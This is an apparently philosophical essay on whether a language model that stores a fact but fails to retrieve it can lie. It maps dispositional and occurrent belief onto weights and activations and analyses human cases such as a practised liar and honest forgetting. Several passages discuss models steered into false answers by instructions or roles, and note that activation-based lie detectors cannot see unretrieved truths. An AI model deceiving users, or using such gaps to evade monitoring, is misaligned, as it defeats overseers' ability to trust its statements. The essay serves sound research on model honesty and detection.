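# Lying and Unretrieved Knowledge in Language Models

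## Stored beliefs, active beliefs and the case in question

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies train them on enormous amounts of writing. The models learn many facts from this writing, but they also state falsehoods. Sometimes the model never learned the relevant fact. Other times it did learn the fact, and will state it correctly when the question is worded differently, but still gives a false answer.

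Whether such an answer can be a lie is partly a question about language models and partly an old question about belief. Lying depends on what the speaker believes, and people believe many things they are not thinking about. The question also matters in practice, because researchers are building lie detectors that read a model's internal activity as it replies, and these cannot detect a fact that plays no part in that activity.

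### Two senses of "believe"

On the standard definition, lying is asserting something that one believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional version, which also requires the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the statement. Don Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* that several philosophers now reject this addition. In both versions, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. The encyclopedia gives an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that the comrade is somewhere else. By chance the comrade is in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has lied even though his statement is true.

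Ibbieta has what he takes to be the truth in mind as he speaks. The definition requires belief, but it does not explicitly require the speaker to have that belief in mind. There are two ways of believing something.

An occurrent belief is active in the thinker's mind at a given moment. A dispositional belief is one that someone holds while not thinking of it, and that can become active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently on the rare occasions when he thinks of it, and dispositionally the rest of the time. The same difference appears in ordinary grammar. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, unlike "Corina is running a six-minute mile." But the first sentence is true only if she would run one under some conditions, so a disposition always implies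 that a matching occurrence is possible.

In *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his Gifford Lectures, the philosopher H. H. Price explained why we need the dispositional sense of belief. For many years he had believed, on his teachers' authority, that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though he almost never thought about it. If only active beliefs counted, he would have stopped believing it whenever he thought about something else, and everyone would lose most of their beliefs when they fell asleep.

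Price observed that philosophers who take believing to be a mental event accept this argument as readily as those who take it to be a disposition. They disagree about whether the active state should also be called belief. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggests that it should not, and calls it occurrent judgement instead. For most purposes "occurrent belief" and "judgement" are interchangeable, but the choice affects definitions of lying. If Schwitzgebel is right, a definition that mentions only what the liar believes cannot require an active state, and anyone who wants to require one has to write "judges".

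A common view treats memory as a warehouse. Someone who learns a fact stores a representation of it. The belief becomes occurrent when the person retrieves that representation for use in reasoning or planning, and stops being occurrent when they move on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some stored beliefs are easier to reach than others and that different prompts bring up different ones, which matters a good deal for language models. An active belief need not be conscious, since it can guide someone's reasoning without that person noticing it.

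Suppose that Harry, who dislikes plaid, is late for a meeting and tells a colleague that the colleague's new plaid tie looks good, without thinking about his own opinion of plaid. Harry believed, in the dispositional but not the occurrent sense, that what he said was false. The standard definition of lying doesn't specify which sense of belief counts, so it leaves open whether he lied.

A tacit belief is one that the thinker never stored as such but would readily infer from what is stored. Most people believe that there are eight planets. It seems natural to say that they also believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, but it is unlikely that they store each of these beliefs separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, which few people have ever considered but nearly everyone would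 accept at once. A thinker retrieves a dispositional belief from memory but has to work out a tacit one. The boundary is vague because how readily a conclusion follows is a matter of degree. Some philosophers also use "dispositional" for tacit beliefs, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long calculation involving two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights stay the same whatever the input, while activations are computed from each input. For example, a network with a single weight of 0.5 multiplies its input by 0.5, so an input of 4 produces an activation of 2, and an input of 10 produces an activation of 5.

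Real models have billions of weights, arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations from the layer before it. Training sets the weights. As Aalto University's teaching text *Neural Networks and Language Models* describes it, the program uses the current weights to compute an output from an input, then adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between that output and the correct one. For a language model, the correct output is the token (a word or part of a word) that came next in a piece of human writing. After many adjustments, the developers stop changing the weights, and the model then uses the same weights for every user and every reply.

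A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The program splits the text so far into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these through the layers. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks one token, then appends it to the input and repeats the process, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes. Each pass yields a single token, so a three-word answer takes several passes, and a fact may be active in one of them and absent from another.

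In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda gives the usual account of how activations relate to facts. Activations represent features of the text that the model is processing, and weights compute later features from earlier ones. In Nanda's example, a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and some activations at the last token of the name represent that the phrase "Eiffel Tower" has just ended. Weights further along can use this to look up a new feature, "is in Paris", which is then present in the activations for later layers to use.

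This look-up is an instance of retrieval, the computation that makes a stored fact active while the model is replying. The warehouse picture is slightly misleading here, because in the simplest designs every weight takes part in every forward pass. The weights that store an unretrieved fact are still used, but they do not produce activations that represent the fact for that particular input.

The distinction between kinds of belief corresponds to the distinction between kinds of number. Chalmers (2025) connected the two in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where he argued that researchers should try to log what an AI system believes and wants from moment to moment. He wrote that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, in its activations. It would encode dispositional attitudes, which are typically inactive but can be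 activated, in its weights. His human example of a dispositional attitude is his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even while asleep. Chalmers prefers the term "judgment" for the active state, much as Schwitzgebel does.

Chalmers made these remarks in passing, introduced them with "roughly speaking" and offered no experiment in support. They are still a sensible starting point because they follow from how language models work. A model's weights persist from one reply to the next, while its activations are specific to the text it is processing.

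The fit is less neat for facts that appear in the prompt. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains that when a model reads a text, it encodes the contents into activations, which the program keeps for use with later tokens, and the weights do not change. A fact from the first page of a long prompt can therefore remain available in the activations without being used, and to that extent it resembles a dispositional belief. The puzzle about lying is sharpest for facts that the model learned in training, because the weights may hold such a fact while nothing in the activations represents it.

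All of this assumes that models can have beliefs in some useful sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys philosophical theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them allow agents built on language models to have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough for attributions of belief to predict their outputs well, which was less true of early models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* disagrees, arguing that a system trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about statistical correlations between tokens. Readers with that worry can adopt Chalmers's "generalized" attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind. On his account, a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a target for it.

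### The Boardwalk question

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can get a fact wrong, using the example of the Boardwalk, a Manchester club where Oasis played its first gig. A model asked which famous band played its first gig there might name the Stone Roses, who did play at the club but had started out elsewhere. Training may never have put the fact into the model's weights, which is the empty shelf of the title. Or the fact may be stored but not retrieved by that question, which is the lost key. In that case, the model may still answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig.

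Language models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting much like the one where it first met the fact, such as after the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts. When they answered without first writing out their reasoning, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. The recall test was strict, since a model had to do well on four differently framed questions about each fact, and a looser test would give a smaller share of failures. Even so, when one of these models makes an error about a fact of this kind, it is more likely to have failed to recall the fact than never to have encoded it.

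For the purposes of lying, two possibilities are too few. The same words, "the Stone Roses", could come out of the model in any of four ways:

1. The fact is missing. The weights do not encode it, and the model produces a band that suits a Manchester club of the period. No rewording of the question would bring out "Oasis", except by luck.
2. The model encodes the fact and does not retrieve it, and nothing in the prompt or the training favours a false answer. Asked about Oasis, it would name the Boardwalk. Asked about the Boardwalk, it arrives at the Stone Roses without the true answer ever becoming active.
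3. The model retrieves the fact and contradicts it. Its activations represent Oasis as the right answer, and it names the Stone Roses regardless, perhaps because a user has instructed it to mislead the contestants in a quiz.
4. The model encodes the fact and does not retrieve it, because an instruction, its training or an assumed role steers the reply elsewhere. A user might tell it to speak as a fan who credits the Stone Roses with every milestone in Manchester music. The model may then go straight to what the fan would say, and never compute the true answer.

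Nobody can tell these cases apart from the reply alone, and knowing the prompt may not be enough either. A model instructed to mislead quiz contestants may first compute "Oasis" so as to avoid it, or it may produce a wrong band without computing the right one at all, and the instruction is the same in both cases. An innocent retrieval failure and a steered one have different causes, but they are even harder to separate by looking for the fact inside the network, because in both the weights hold the fact and the activations do not.

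A liar must believe that the statement is false, so to lie here the model would have to believe that the Stone Roses did not play their first gig at the Boardwalk. A model is unlikely to store that denial as a separate item. The denial follows from the fact about Oasis and the question's assumption that only one famous band fits. The belief that would make the reply a lie is therefore probably tacit and rests on a stored fact, as in most human lies. The cases differ in whether the stored fact exists and whether it is active.

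Among the four replies, the lies may not be the same ones that a detector of active states can pick out. A detector that searches a model's activations for the true answer can find "Oasis" only where the model has retrieved it. If a liar must have the truth actively in mind, those are the replies the detector needs to catch. If dispositional belief is enough, a model could lie while its activations contained no trace of the true answer, although the instruction or role that steered the reply might leave its own traces.

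## Whether a liar must have the truth in mind

Most definitions of lying, including the standard one, leave open whether the liar's disbelief has to be active. Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think* starts from Don Fallis's version of the traditional definition, in which the liar intends the hearer to believe the statement because the liar said it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the traditional definition on misleading truths, double bluffs and polite untruths, but whether these are lies doesn't depend on whether the speaker is thinking of the truth.

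Philosophers have argued more about the other conditions. Some reject the requirement that a liar intend to deceive, because people tell bald-faced lies even when everyone present knows the truth. A review of Andreas Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews endorses his suggestion that such a liar may want hearers to accept a claim without believing it. According to the summary in Freitag's *Lying and self-defeating prophecies* (2024), Viebahn replaces plain assertion with any communicative act that commits the speaker to its content, so that people can lie without speaking literally. None of these revisions changes the word "believes" in the definition. Freitag asks when the liar's disbelief has to occur, but only in a footnote, and he sets the question aside for simplicity.

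### A practised liar and a forgetful colleague

Dana spent four years in prison. When she was released, she decided to tell people that she had been working in Canada, and she has told them so for twenty years. At a party, a new neighbour asks where she lived before. Dana answers, "Canada, for a while," without thinking of the prison at all.

It is hard to deny that Dana has lied, even though she believes that her answer is false only in the dispositional sense. Practised liars like her are therefore the best argument for the dispositional view, on which a stored belief is enough. If lying required an active belief, Dana would have lied the first few times, when the story took some effort, but oddly would have stopped lying once she knew it by heart.

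Pepp describes a similar character, who trained all year to run a mile in under five minutes, finished in 5:25, and claims to have broken five minutes whenever sport comes up. She does not discuss what this person has in mind each time, but she remarks that liars typically notice they are saying something false, and that lying does not seem to require noticing this.

Dana's knowledge of the truth may still be active below her awareness and keep her story consistent. In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) calls a belief activated when it is ready to influence what someone does or thinks. For example, the belief that green means go is activated when someone is driving. Dana's knowledge of her prison term is probably activated in this sense, because a question about her Canadian employer would put her on her guard. But a belief can be ready to influence someone without doing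 so, and Dana could have given tonight's answer from habit alone.

The dispositional view has trouble with honest forgetting. Ravi's team moved its Monday meeting to Tuesday. Ravi read and understood the message, but when a colleague asked him about the meeting, he said in good faith that it was on Monday. An hour later he remembered the message. His belief that the meeting was on Tuesday was stored the whole time, like Price's belief about the date of Rome's founding. So Ravi said something he dispositionally believed to be false, and he intended his colleague to believe it. If stored belief is enough, he meets every condition in Fallis's version, even though he made an honest mistake and did not lie.

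A defender of the dispositional view could answer that Ravi did not intend to deceive, and in the everyday sense he didn't, because he did not mean to leave anyone with a false belief. But Fallis's condition requires only that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement, and Ravi did intend that. If the condition were strengthened to require an intention to deceive, Ravi would not count as lying, but the whole distinction between lies and memory failures would then depend on an intention that many philosophers no longer think lying requires.

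Another answer is that Ravi had temporarily stopped believing the meeting was on Tuesday, since the belief did not come to mind when he needed it. This is less plausible. If the colleague had asked what he was doing on Tuesday, he might have mentioned the meeting at once, and it would be strange if his beliefs depended on which question he was asked.

### Judging against one's own belief

Ravi cannot retrieve his stored belief, and he actively judges that the meeting is on Monday. Some people have a stored belief that guides much of what they do, but still judge the opposite when they consider the matter. Pepp takes an example from Chan and Kahane, who adapted it from Christopher Peacocke. A British professor's hiring decisions and letters of recommendation show that she believes British degrees are superior, though she is unaware of this belief. When she looks at the evidence, she judges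 that degrees from other countries are just as good. A newspaper asks her to compare British and American universities, and she replies that British universities are the best in the world, hoping to prevent funding cuts.

She seems to be lying, although her stored belief agrees with what she says. If she had instead told the newspaper that the universities were equally good, the dispositional view would count that as the lie, because it contradicts her stored belief. Pepp rightly finds this unacceptable.

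The professor may not really have the stored belief. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* rejects intellectualism, the view that people whose behaviour conflicts with what they say and consciously judge believe what they say. If intellectualism is right, the professor believes that the universities are equal, and the traditional definition already classes her boast as a lie. Pepp's reply does not depend on whether intellectualism is right. The professor is clearly being untruthful even if it is unclear what she believes, so her untruthfulness can't consist in the belief.

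Going by what the speaker judges while speaking gives the right result for both of the professor's possible answers and for Ravi. This suggests the judgement view, on which lying is asserting what you judge to be false. Krstic's *Lying by Asserting What You Believe is True* supports this view with a rare kind of delusion, which he calls transparent. Someone with such a delusion believes something, correctly reports believing it, and judges it to be false. His example is a man who believes that he is Hitler but says that of course he isn't, because Hitler is dead and he is alive.

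Krstic explains this by saying that people evaluate their thoughts in two steps, either of which can fail. They first strip a thought of its emotional and personal associations, and then check it against what they know about the world. Some parents cannot believe their child takes drugs even while looking at the child's bong, because the thought's emotional importance interferes with the check. The second step fails in the man who believes he is Hitler. He has a judgement that ought to make him give up the belief, but he never connects the two in a way that would lead him to revise it.

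If this man told someone that he was Hitler in order to mislead them, Krstic would count the statement as a lie, even though the man confidently believes he is Hitler. One could object that a person who judges a thought to be false does not believe it but merely can't get rid of it. Even if Krstic is right that the man's thought is a belief, the case does not settle whether a liar must have the truth actively in mind.

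The deluded man's belief and judgement are both conscious, and the professor's judgement is also available to her as she speaks. These cases indicate that when a belief and a judgement conflict, the judgement decides whether the speaker lies. The judgement view is convincing as a claim about such conflicts, but the cases do not show that a speaker who makes no judgement at the time cannot lie. Dana has no such conflict, because she believes that she was never in Canada and would judge the same if she considered it. If the view requires every liar to judge the statement false while making it, it implies that Dana is not lying.

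### Sincerity and conscious attitudes

Some philosophers approach the same problem through insincerity, which is broader than lying. People can offer insincere thanks, for example, without lying. *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) sets out John Searle's version of the usual account, which is that a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses, such as gratitude for thanks or belief for an assertion.

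Eriksson tests this account on two people who are wrong about their own tastes. Michael mistakenly thinks he likes cherries, and says so. He seems sincere, although he lacks the liking he expresses. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but thinks she dislikes it. To get into an ice cream factory that admits only enthusiasts, she tells the guards she loves vanilla. She seems insincere, although she has the liking she expresses. For reasons like these, Ridge proposed that a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker believes they are in the state of mind they believe it expresses. D. H. Mellor had earlier suggested, more simply, that to assert something sincerely is to say what one believes one believes.

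Ridge's condition works well for Ravi. Asked whether he believes that the meeting is on Monday, Ravi would say yes, because he can report only what he can recall. It also works for the professor, who would tell anyone that she thinks the universities are equal. Dana's case raises the question about stored belief again, because at the party she is thinking about neither the prison nor her own beliefs. Ridge's condition counts her as insincere only if an inactive belief about her own mind is enough.

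In *Lying & Insincerity*, Stokke treats insincerity as shallow, meaning that it depends on conscious attitudes and not on deeper motivations. According to Pepp, he had earlier identified insincerity with failing to assent mentally to what one says, where assenting means affirming the claim in one's own thinking. This account fits the professor's case very well.

Dana's case is harder to classify. On a literal reading of Stokke's condition she is insincere, because she isn't considering whether "Canada" is true and so does not mentally assent to it. But the same reading would make a tour guide insincere if he recited, while planning his dinner, that work on a cathedral finished in 1248. He surely isn't insincere, since he believes this and would affirm it if anyone asked. Counting dispositions to assent as well as acts of assent would avoid this result, but would also give up the idea that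 only what is conscious at the time matters.

Unnsteinsson thinks that attitudes a speaker is unaware of can determine whether they are sincere. In his example, a speaker is firmly convinced that their friend Peg ought to have a golden bathtub for her birthday. They would be ashamed to hold such an opinion, so when they say, "A golden bathtub would be nice," they think they are only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson argues that the remark expresses the hidden conviction, and that its sincerity depends on that conviction. The example works because the sentence suits a suggestion and a firm opinion equally well. He accepts that the argument would fail for someone who says that it is raining while believing that it is not. The argument weakens the claim that conscious attitudes always determine sincerity, but it doesn't directly help with an outright falsehood like Dana's.

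Eriksson doubts there is a single right answer. People disagree about whether Michael and Sara are sincere, and he thinks the best explanation is that "sincerity" covers several conceptions. One requires the speaker to have the state of mind expressed, another requires openness, and a third concerns how speakers present themselves. If he is right, philosophers who derive a theory of lying from a theory of insincerity have to say which conception they mean.

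Pepp considers a condition that avoids several of these difficulties, on which a speaker is untruthful if they are disposed to dissent mentally from what they say. Nothing has to be active in the speaker's mind, so Dana counts as untruthful, and the tour guide does not. The professor counts as untruthful when she boasts, because she would reject the boast on reflection. Whether Ravi counts depends on how much reflection is allowed. If he would still affirm "Monday" on considering the question, he is honest. But five seconds of thought might have brought the message back. In that case he was disposed to dissent all along, and he would count as a liar for answering too quickly.

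### Connecting the belief to the statement

The views so far treat what a speaker believes and what they say as separate. On these views, someone who makes a claim and has the right kind of negative attitude toward it is untruthful, whether or not that attitude influenced what they said. Pepp argues against this with the story of an anxious dinner host.

A host knows that one of his guests, Isaac, is a vegetarian. He knows little else about Isaac, and he has worked hard to provide vegetarian dishes. But he also wants everyone to have a fair share of everything, so when he sees that nobody is passing Isaac the steak, he says, "Isaac might like some meat." Pepp allows that the host may be reminding himself as he speaks that Isaac does not want any. The host then has the truth in mind and even disagrees with what he is saying, but he is muddled and is not lying.

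The host intends to deceive, at least on Fallis's version of that condition. He speaks in earnest, and wants the other guests to believe him and pass the steak, which is all that this version requires. On this version, then, we can't use the obvious reason for calling him untruthful but not a liar, which is that he doesn't intend to deceive.

The host does not lie despite having the truth in mind, and Dana lies without having it in mind. The difference seems to depend on how the speaker's belief relates to the words. For Pepp, untruthfulness involves a tight connection between saying something and the thinking that motivates and sustains it. She finds a partial parallel in Chan and Kahane, who do not identify insincerity with any one attitude and look instead at what motivates the speaker to make the assertion. Eriksson quotes a related remark by Bernard Williams, that "insincerity requires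 me to adjust the content of what I say". Ravi gave the first answer that came to him, without adjusting it. Dana answered just as spontaneously, but she had adjusted the content of her answer twenty years earlier.

These remarks suggest an intermediate view, on which a speaker lies if they chose a statement, now or earlier, taking into account their belief that it was false, and still hold that belief when they make it. The truth must have been active in their mind at some point, but it need not be active when they speak. This view is a reconstruction, and no philosopher discussed here defends it in this form. Pepp's account is the closest, but she does not extend it to a belief that was active only in the past.

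To be lying, a speaker must still hold the belief, because people can come to believe their own stories. If Dana's memory had failed and she now sincerely remembered four years in Canada, her answer would be an error rather than a lie, even though her story began as one.

A variant of the intermediate view drops the condition about history and requires instead that the stored belief explain the statement. This fits Dana well, since she would never have mentioned Canada if she had not been in prison. But another of Pepp's characters, in a conversation where everyone is bragging, claims to have earned a PhD at the age of ten. The boaster knows this is untrue but would have said the same thing if it had been true. The disbelief therefore does not explain the boast, even though the boast is plainly a lie.

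The variant also counts too many statements as lies. Suppose the message to Ravi had read "not Monday any more", and "Monday" was the word he remembered. His memory of the message would then partly explain his false answer, but only by accident. A better test is whether the speaker took the falsehood into account when choosing the words, as the boaster did and Ravi did not.

The intermediate view may be too lenient towards careless speakers. A car salesman's pitch includes the line "This model has never had a recall," which was true when he learned it. Last month he read and understood a recall notice for the model, but he still recites the line without connecting the two. He has a stored belief that the line is false, so on the dispositional view he is lying to every customer. On the intermediate view he is not lying yet, though he may deserve blame for carelessness. If he later remembers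 the notice and decides to keep the line, then on that view his recitals from then on are lies, even those he gives without thinking.

Harry praised a colleague's plaid tie without thinking of his dislike of plaid. If he was merely being polite out of habit, he resembles the salesman. If he decided long ago to praise his colleagues' clothes even when he finds them ugly, he is closer to Dana, though he settled on a policy and never considered this tie. The intermediate view would need a further clause on whether a general willingness to say false things is enough for lying.

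The table applies four views to the main cases. The last row gives the answer that seems right before any theory.

| What the liar needs | Dana says "Canada" | Ravi says "Monday" | The professor says British universities are best | The professor says they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored belief that the statement is false | Lie | Lie | No lie | Lie |
| A judgement, while speaking, that it is false | No lie | No lie | Lie | No lie |
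| A disposition to dissent from it | Lie | Depends on how much reflection is allowed | Lie | No lie |
| A choice of words made in the light of its falsehood | Lie | No lie | Lie | No lie |
| Answer that seems right | Lie | No lie | Lie | No lie |

The fit in the fourth row is weaker evidence for the intermediate view than it looks, because the view was designed around these cases. The anxious host case is somewhat better evidence, because Pepp devised it for a different purpose and it undermines the disposition-to-dissent view, which is otherwise the intermediate view's closest competitor.

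### Not believing, disbelieving conditionally and knowing

Three other disputes about the liar's state of mind overlap with this one. In one, Thomas Carson holds that a liar need not believe the statement is false. According to Freitag, Carson requires only that the liar think it probably false or not believe it. On this account people can lie about things they are unsure of, though Pepp reports that Jennifer Saul would call this bullshitting instead. The weaker condition also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which introduces the most widely accepted definition of lying with Arnold Isenberg's wording, in which a liar is someone "who does not believe" the statement. The encyclopedia then restates the definition to require believing the statement false.

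Carson's weaker condition makes it more important to specify the sense of belief. In the active sense, people fail to believe a statement whenever their minds are elsewhere. Dana would then correctly count as a liar even if the prison never crossed her mind, but the daydreaming tour guide would also meet the condition. Anyone who adopts Carson's condition therefore has to read "believe" dispositionally or accept that people can lie by reciting things they are sure of.

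Freitag's own proposal concerns what the liar disbelieves. He imagines that King Charles III believes his jewels will be safe in the Welsh town of Eglwyswrw. If Charles says so publicly, thieves will learn where the jewels are and try to steal them. For political reasons he has to try to say it, but he has often failed to pronounce the town's name and expects to fail again, so he still believes the jewels will be safe. He then pronounces it correctly without noticing. Freitag holds that Charles has lied by asserting something he believes.

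The result is the opposite in a reversed version of the story, where Charles thinks the jewels are no longer safe. He knows that if he manages to declare them safe again, the police will rush to protect them, to preserve public trust in the new king. He again expects to stumble over the name but succeeds without realising it. He has been truthful even though he has asserted something he disbelieves.

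Freitag concludes that a liar must disbelieve the statement conditionally on making it. That is, if the speaker revised their beliefs to include the fact that they were making the statement, they would believe it to be false. In most cases the condition makes no difference, since saying that it rained last night has no bearing on whether it did. The verdicts on Dana, Ravi and the professor therefore do not change.

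Conditional disbelief seems dispositional, because it concerns how someone would revise their beliefs, not a revision they have made. Freitag notes that his characters may lack the ordinary disbelief throughout the assertion. Charles therefore lies with neither a stored nor an active belief that the jewels are in danger, though he knows that his statement will be false if he makes it. Freitag also points out that Krstic could adopt the same change, so that a liar would judge the statement false on the condition that she makes it. The proposal changes the content of the liar's attitude but leaves open whether that attitude must be active.

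The remaining dispute is over whether lying requires more than believing that what one says is false. Turri, Benton and Holguín argue that people lie only when they say what they know to be false. Marsili, in *Lying*, traces a similar thought to Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom the liar is "in complete possession of the truth". People possess much knowledge that they are not using, though Sartre's phrase suggests someone who has the truth in mind. Read in the ordinary way, the knowledge account makes Ravi a liar, since he knew all along that the meeting was on Tuesday.

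Turri's argument for the account begins from the idea that people are entitled to assert only what they know. Lying is a way of cheating at assertion, and to cheat is to break a rule knowingly, which Marsili spells out as intentionally and successfully. Ravi broke no rule intentionally, so the argument supports a more demanding condition than stored knowledge. It fits the intermediate view better than the definition Turri draws from it. Marsili also objects that the argument at most requires liars to know that they do not know what they assert, a requirement that someone who sincerely states a hunch could meet.

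Marsili's main objection uses pairs of twins. Pinocchio owes Lucignolo 15 liras, has 20 in a hidden pocket, and says that he doesn't have 15 on him. His twin Bucocchio, in another town, has the same debt, hid the same amount, and says the same thing, but some of his money has fallen out through a hole in the pocket. Bucocchio doesn't know that his statement is false, and it may even be true. Both twins seem to have lied, but on the knowledge account only Pinocchio has. Marsili cites survey research in which people consistently called untruthful statements lies even when they happened to be true. An earlier survey had mixed results, which later researchers attributed to the phrasing of its question.

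Holguín suggests that Bucocchio deserves blame because he believes that he is lying. Holguín appeals to the principle that if one person's act is open to criticism, the act of anyone alike in the relevant inner respects is open to some criticism too. Marsili replies that "some" is too weak, because the twins seem equally blameworthy. This is a good reason to prefer belief to knowledge, but it doesn't help decide between stored and active belief, because the twins have the same thoughts in different circumstances, whereas Dana and Ravi differ in their histories and states of mind.

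### Saying what one thinks is false

Even the ordinary description of a liar as someone who says what they think is false is hard to make precise. Some of Pepp's cases concern how the speaker thinks of the person they are talking about. Sue sees a man on the bus from behind, with a bag of beach gear, and decides he is skipping work. Later she tells her boss that Tom, a rival, has skipped work to go to the beach, although she has just seen Tom in his office. The man on the bus was Tom, carrying gear he had borrowed from a co-worker. So in one sense Sue believes, of Tom, exactly what she tells her boss, but she is still lying.

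Pepp takes a case from Saul Kripke in which Peter has heard of a politician called Paderewski, whom he considers unmusical, and of a gifted musician called Paderewski. Peter doesn't realise that they are the same man. Speaking of the musician, he says truthfully that Paderewski is musically talented. As he speaks, he may be thinking that the same sentence is untrue of the politician. He is then actively rejecting the sentence he is uttering while still being truthful. As with the anxious host, actively rejecting one's own words is not enough to make one untruthful.

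Pepp uses two imaginary drugs to challenge the natural response, which is to look at what speakers believe about their own act of speaking. In one case, interrogators question a jewel thief who is convinced they have given her a truth serum. She thinks the serum makes true statements seem false to her as she plans and utters them. She tries to lie anyway, since the serum is not perfectly reliable, and names a place where she does not think the jewels are. She thinks she has very likely told the truth, but nobody has drugged her, and she has lied.

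A witness to the theft believes that the thieves have injected her with a liar serum, which makes false statements seem true. She tries to be honest and tells the police that there were six people in the getaway car, though she believes this is probably false. She has been truthful, so believing that one's statement is false is neither necessary nor sufficient for being untruthful.

A liar need not intend to say something false either. Some liars do, such as someone who wants to name any place except the one where a friend is hiding. The boaster who falsely claims to have a PhD does not, and would be delighted if the claim were true. Pepp compares such speakers to Michael Bratman's example of a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down her sneakers but isn't trying to wear them down.

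Pepp then tries combining the two ideas, so that an untruthful speaker must either intend to say something false or believe they are doing so. She finds a possible exception in an employee who has spent an hour on the internet but tells her boss she was working on a report. The employee doesn't care whether her statement is false, and she doesn't think it is false, because she too believes she has taken a truth serum. She may conclude afterwards that she must have been working on the report. Pepp is unsure whether this employee is untruthful.

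In her view, a definition needs some part of doing a thing intentionally other than doing it, aiming at it, or believing that one is doing it. Philosophers of action have not agreed on what that part is. The intermediate view also depends on it, in the phrase "in the light of a belief that it was false". The jewel thief chose her words because she believed the jewels were elsewhere, and only afterwards expected those words to be true. The intermediate view counts her as a liar and the witness as truthful only if what matters is how the speaker regarded the statement when choosing it, not what the speaker thought of it afterwards.

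## People who speak falsely because they fail to recall what they know

Ravi's mistake about the Monday meeting is invented, but psychologists can produce a similar one in most people by asking, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that most people answer "two" straight away, often even when they know the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first examined this effect in 1981, and psychologists now call it the Moses illusion.

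People who answer "two" in earnest accept that Moses took the animals, which contradicts something they dispositionally believe. But some of them may have noticed the error and let it pass. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, people expect conversation to be cooperative and questions to have answers, so a respondent might think "she means Noah" and answer the question she meant to ask. That respondent would have retrieved the truth. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* therefore includes "can't be answered" among the options and lets respondents win or lose money on their answers. Someone who still chooses "two" has no reason to overlook the error out of politeness, and has probably missed it.

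*Fact or Fake?* (Fazio, 2020) discusses misinformation in terms of knowledge neglect, the failure to use relevant knowledge that one has. Fazio remarks that people tend to see misinformation as a problem for others and assume they would recognise a false claim themselves. Research on repetition suggests they are overconfident.

### Repeated falsehoods

People tend to judge statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, according to the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, participants read a set of statements and later judge the truth of a mixture of repeated and new ones. Researchers long assumed that the effect occurred only when people were unsure whether a statement was true. On that assumption, repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean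 on Earth" should not persuade anyone who knows that the Pacific is larger.

Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowing about a subject protects people from the effect of repetition in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Half of their statements concerned things the participants knew about, and half did not. Repetition made both kinds of statement seem truer.

They compared two explanations, which differ over whether people consult their knowledge first or go by fluency, the ease with which they process a statement. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that fluency leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they answer "true" when guessing. If people consult their knowledge first and use fluency only when that fails, they will call a false statement true with probability

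(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G].

If fluency comes first, and knowledge matters only when fluency has not already settled the answer, the probability is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

Suppose that K is 0.9 and G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If knowledge comes first, the error rate rises only from 5.5% to 6.5%. If fluency comes first, it rises from 14.5% to 33.5%, even though the participants know just as much as before.

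The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges their conclusion. It points out that different values of F and G in the original knowledge-first model produced the same predictions, so the data could not determine either value. It also allows that knowledge may be harder to use against a false statement than in support of a true one. The statement "Desert animals often sleep during the night" is a poor reminder that they often sleep during the day, and a reader who does remember that fact still has to notice the conflict. With these changes, the two models fitted earlier data about equally well. Two new experiments, with 324 participants, favoured the knowledge-first model.

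In both models, people can overlook what they know, but the models differ on how often repetition causes this. In either model, a participant who wrongly calls the Atlantic the largest ocean has either answered without using memory or searched it without finding the answer.

### Why nobody calls these speakers liars

Such a participant sincerely contradicts a stored belief, but nobody would say that she lied. This could be because the truth was not active in her mind, or because she did not intend to deceive anyone. Both are true of her, so we can't determine from her case which is the reason.

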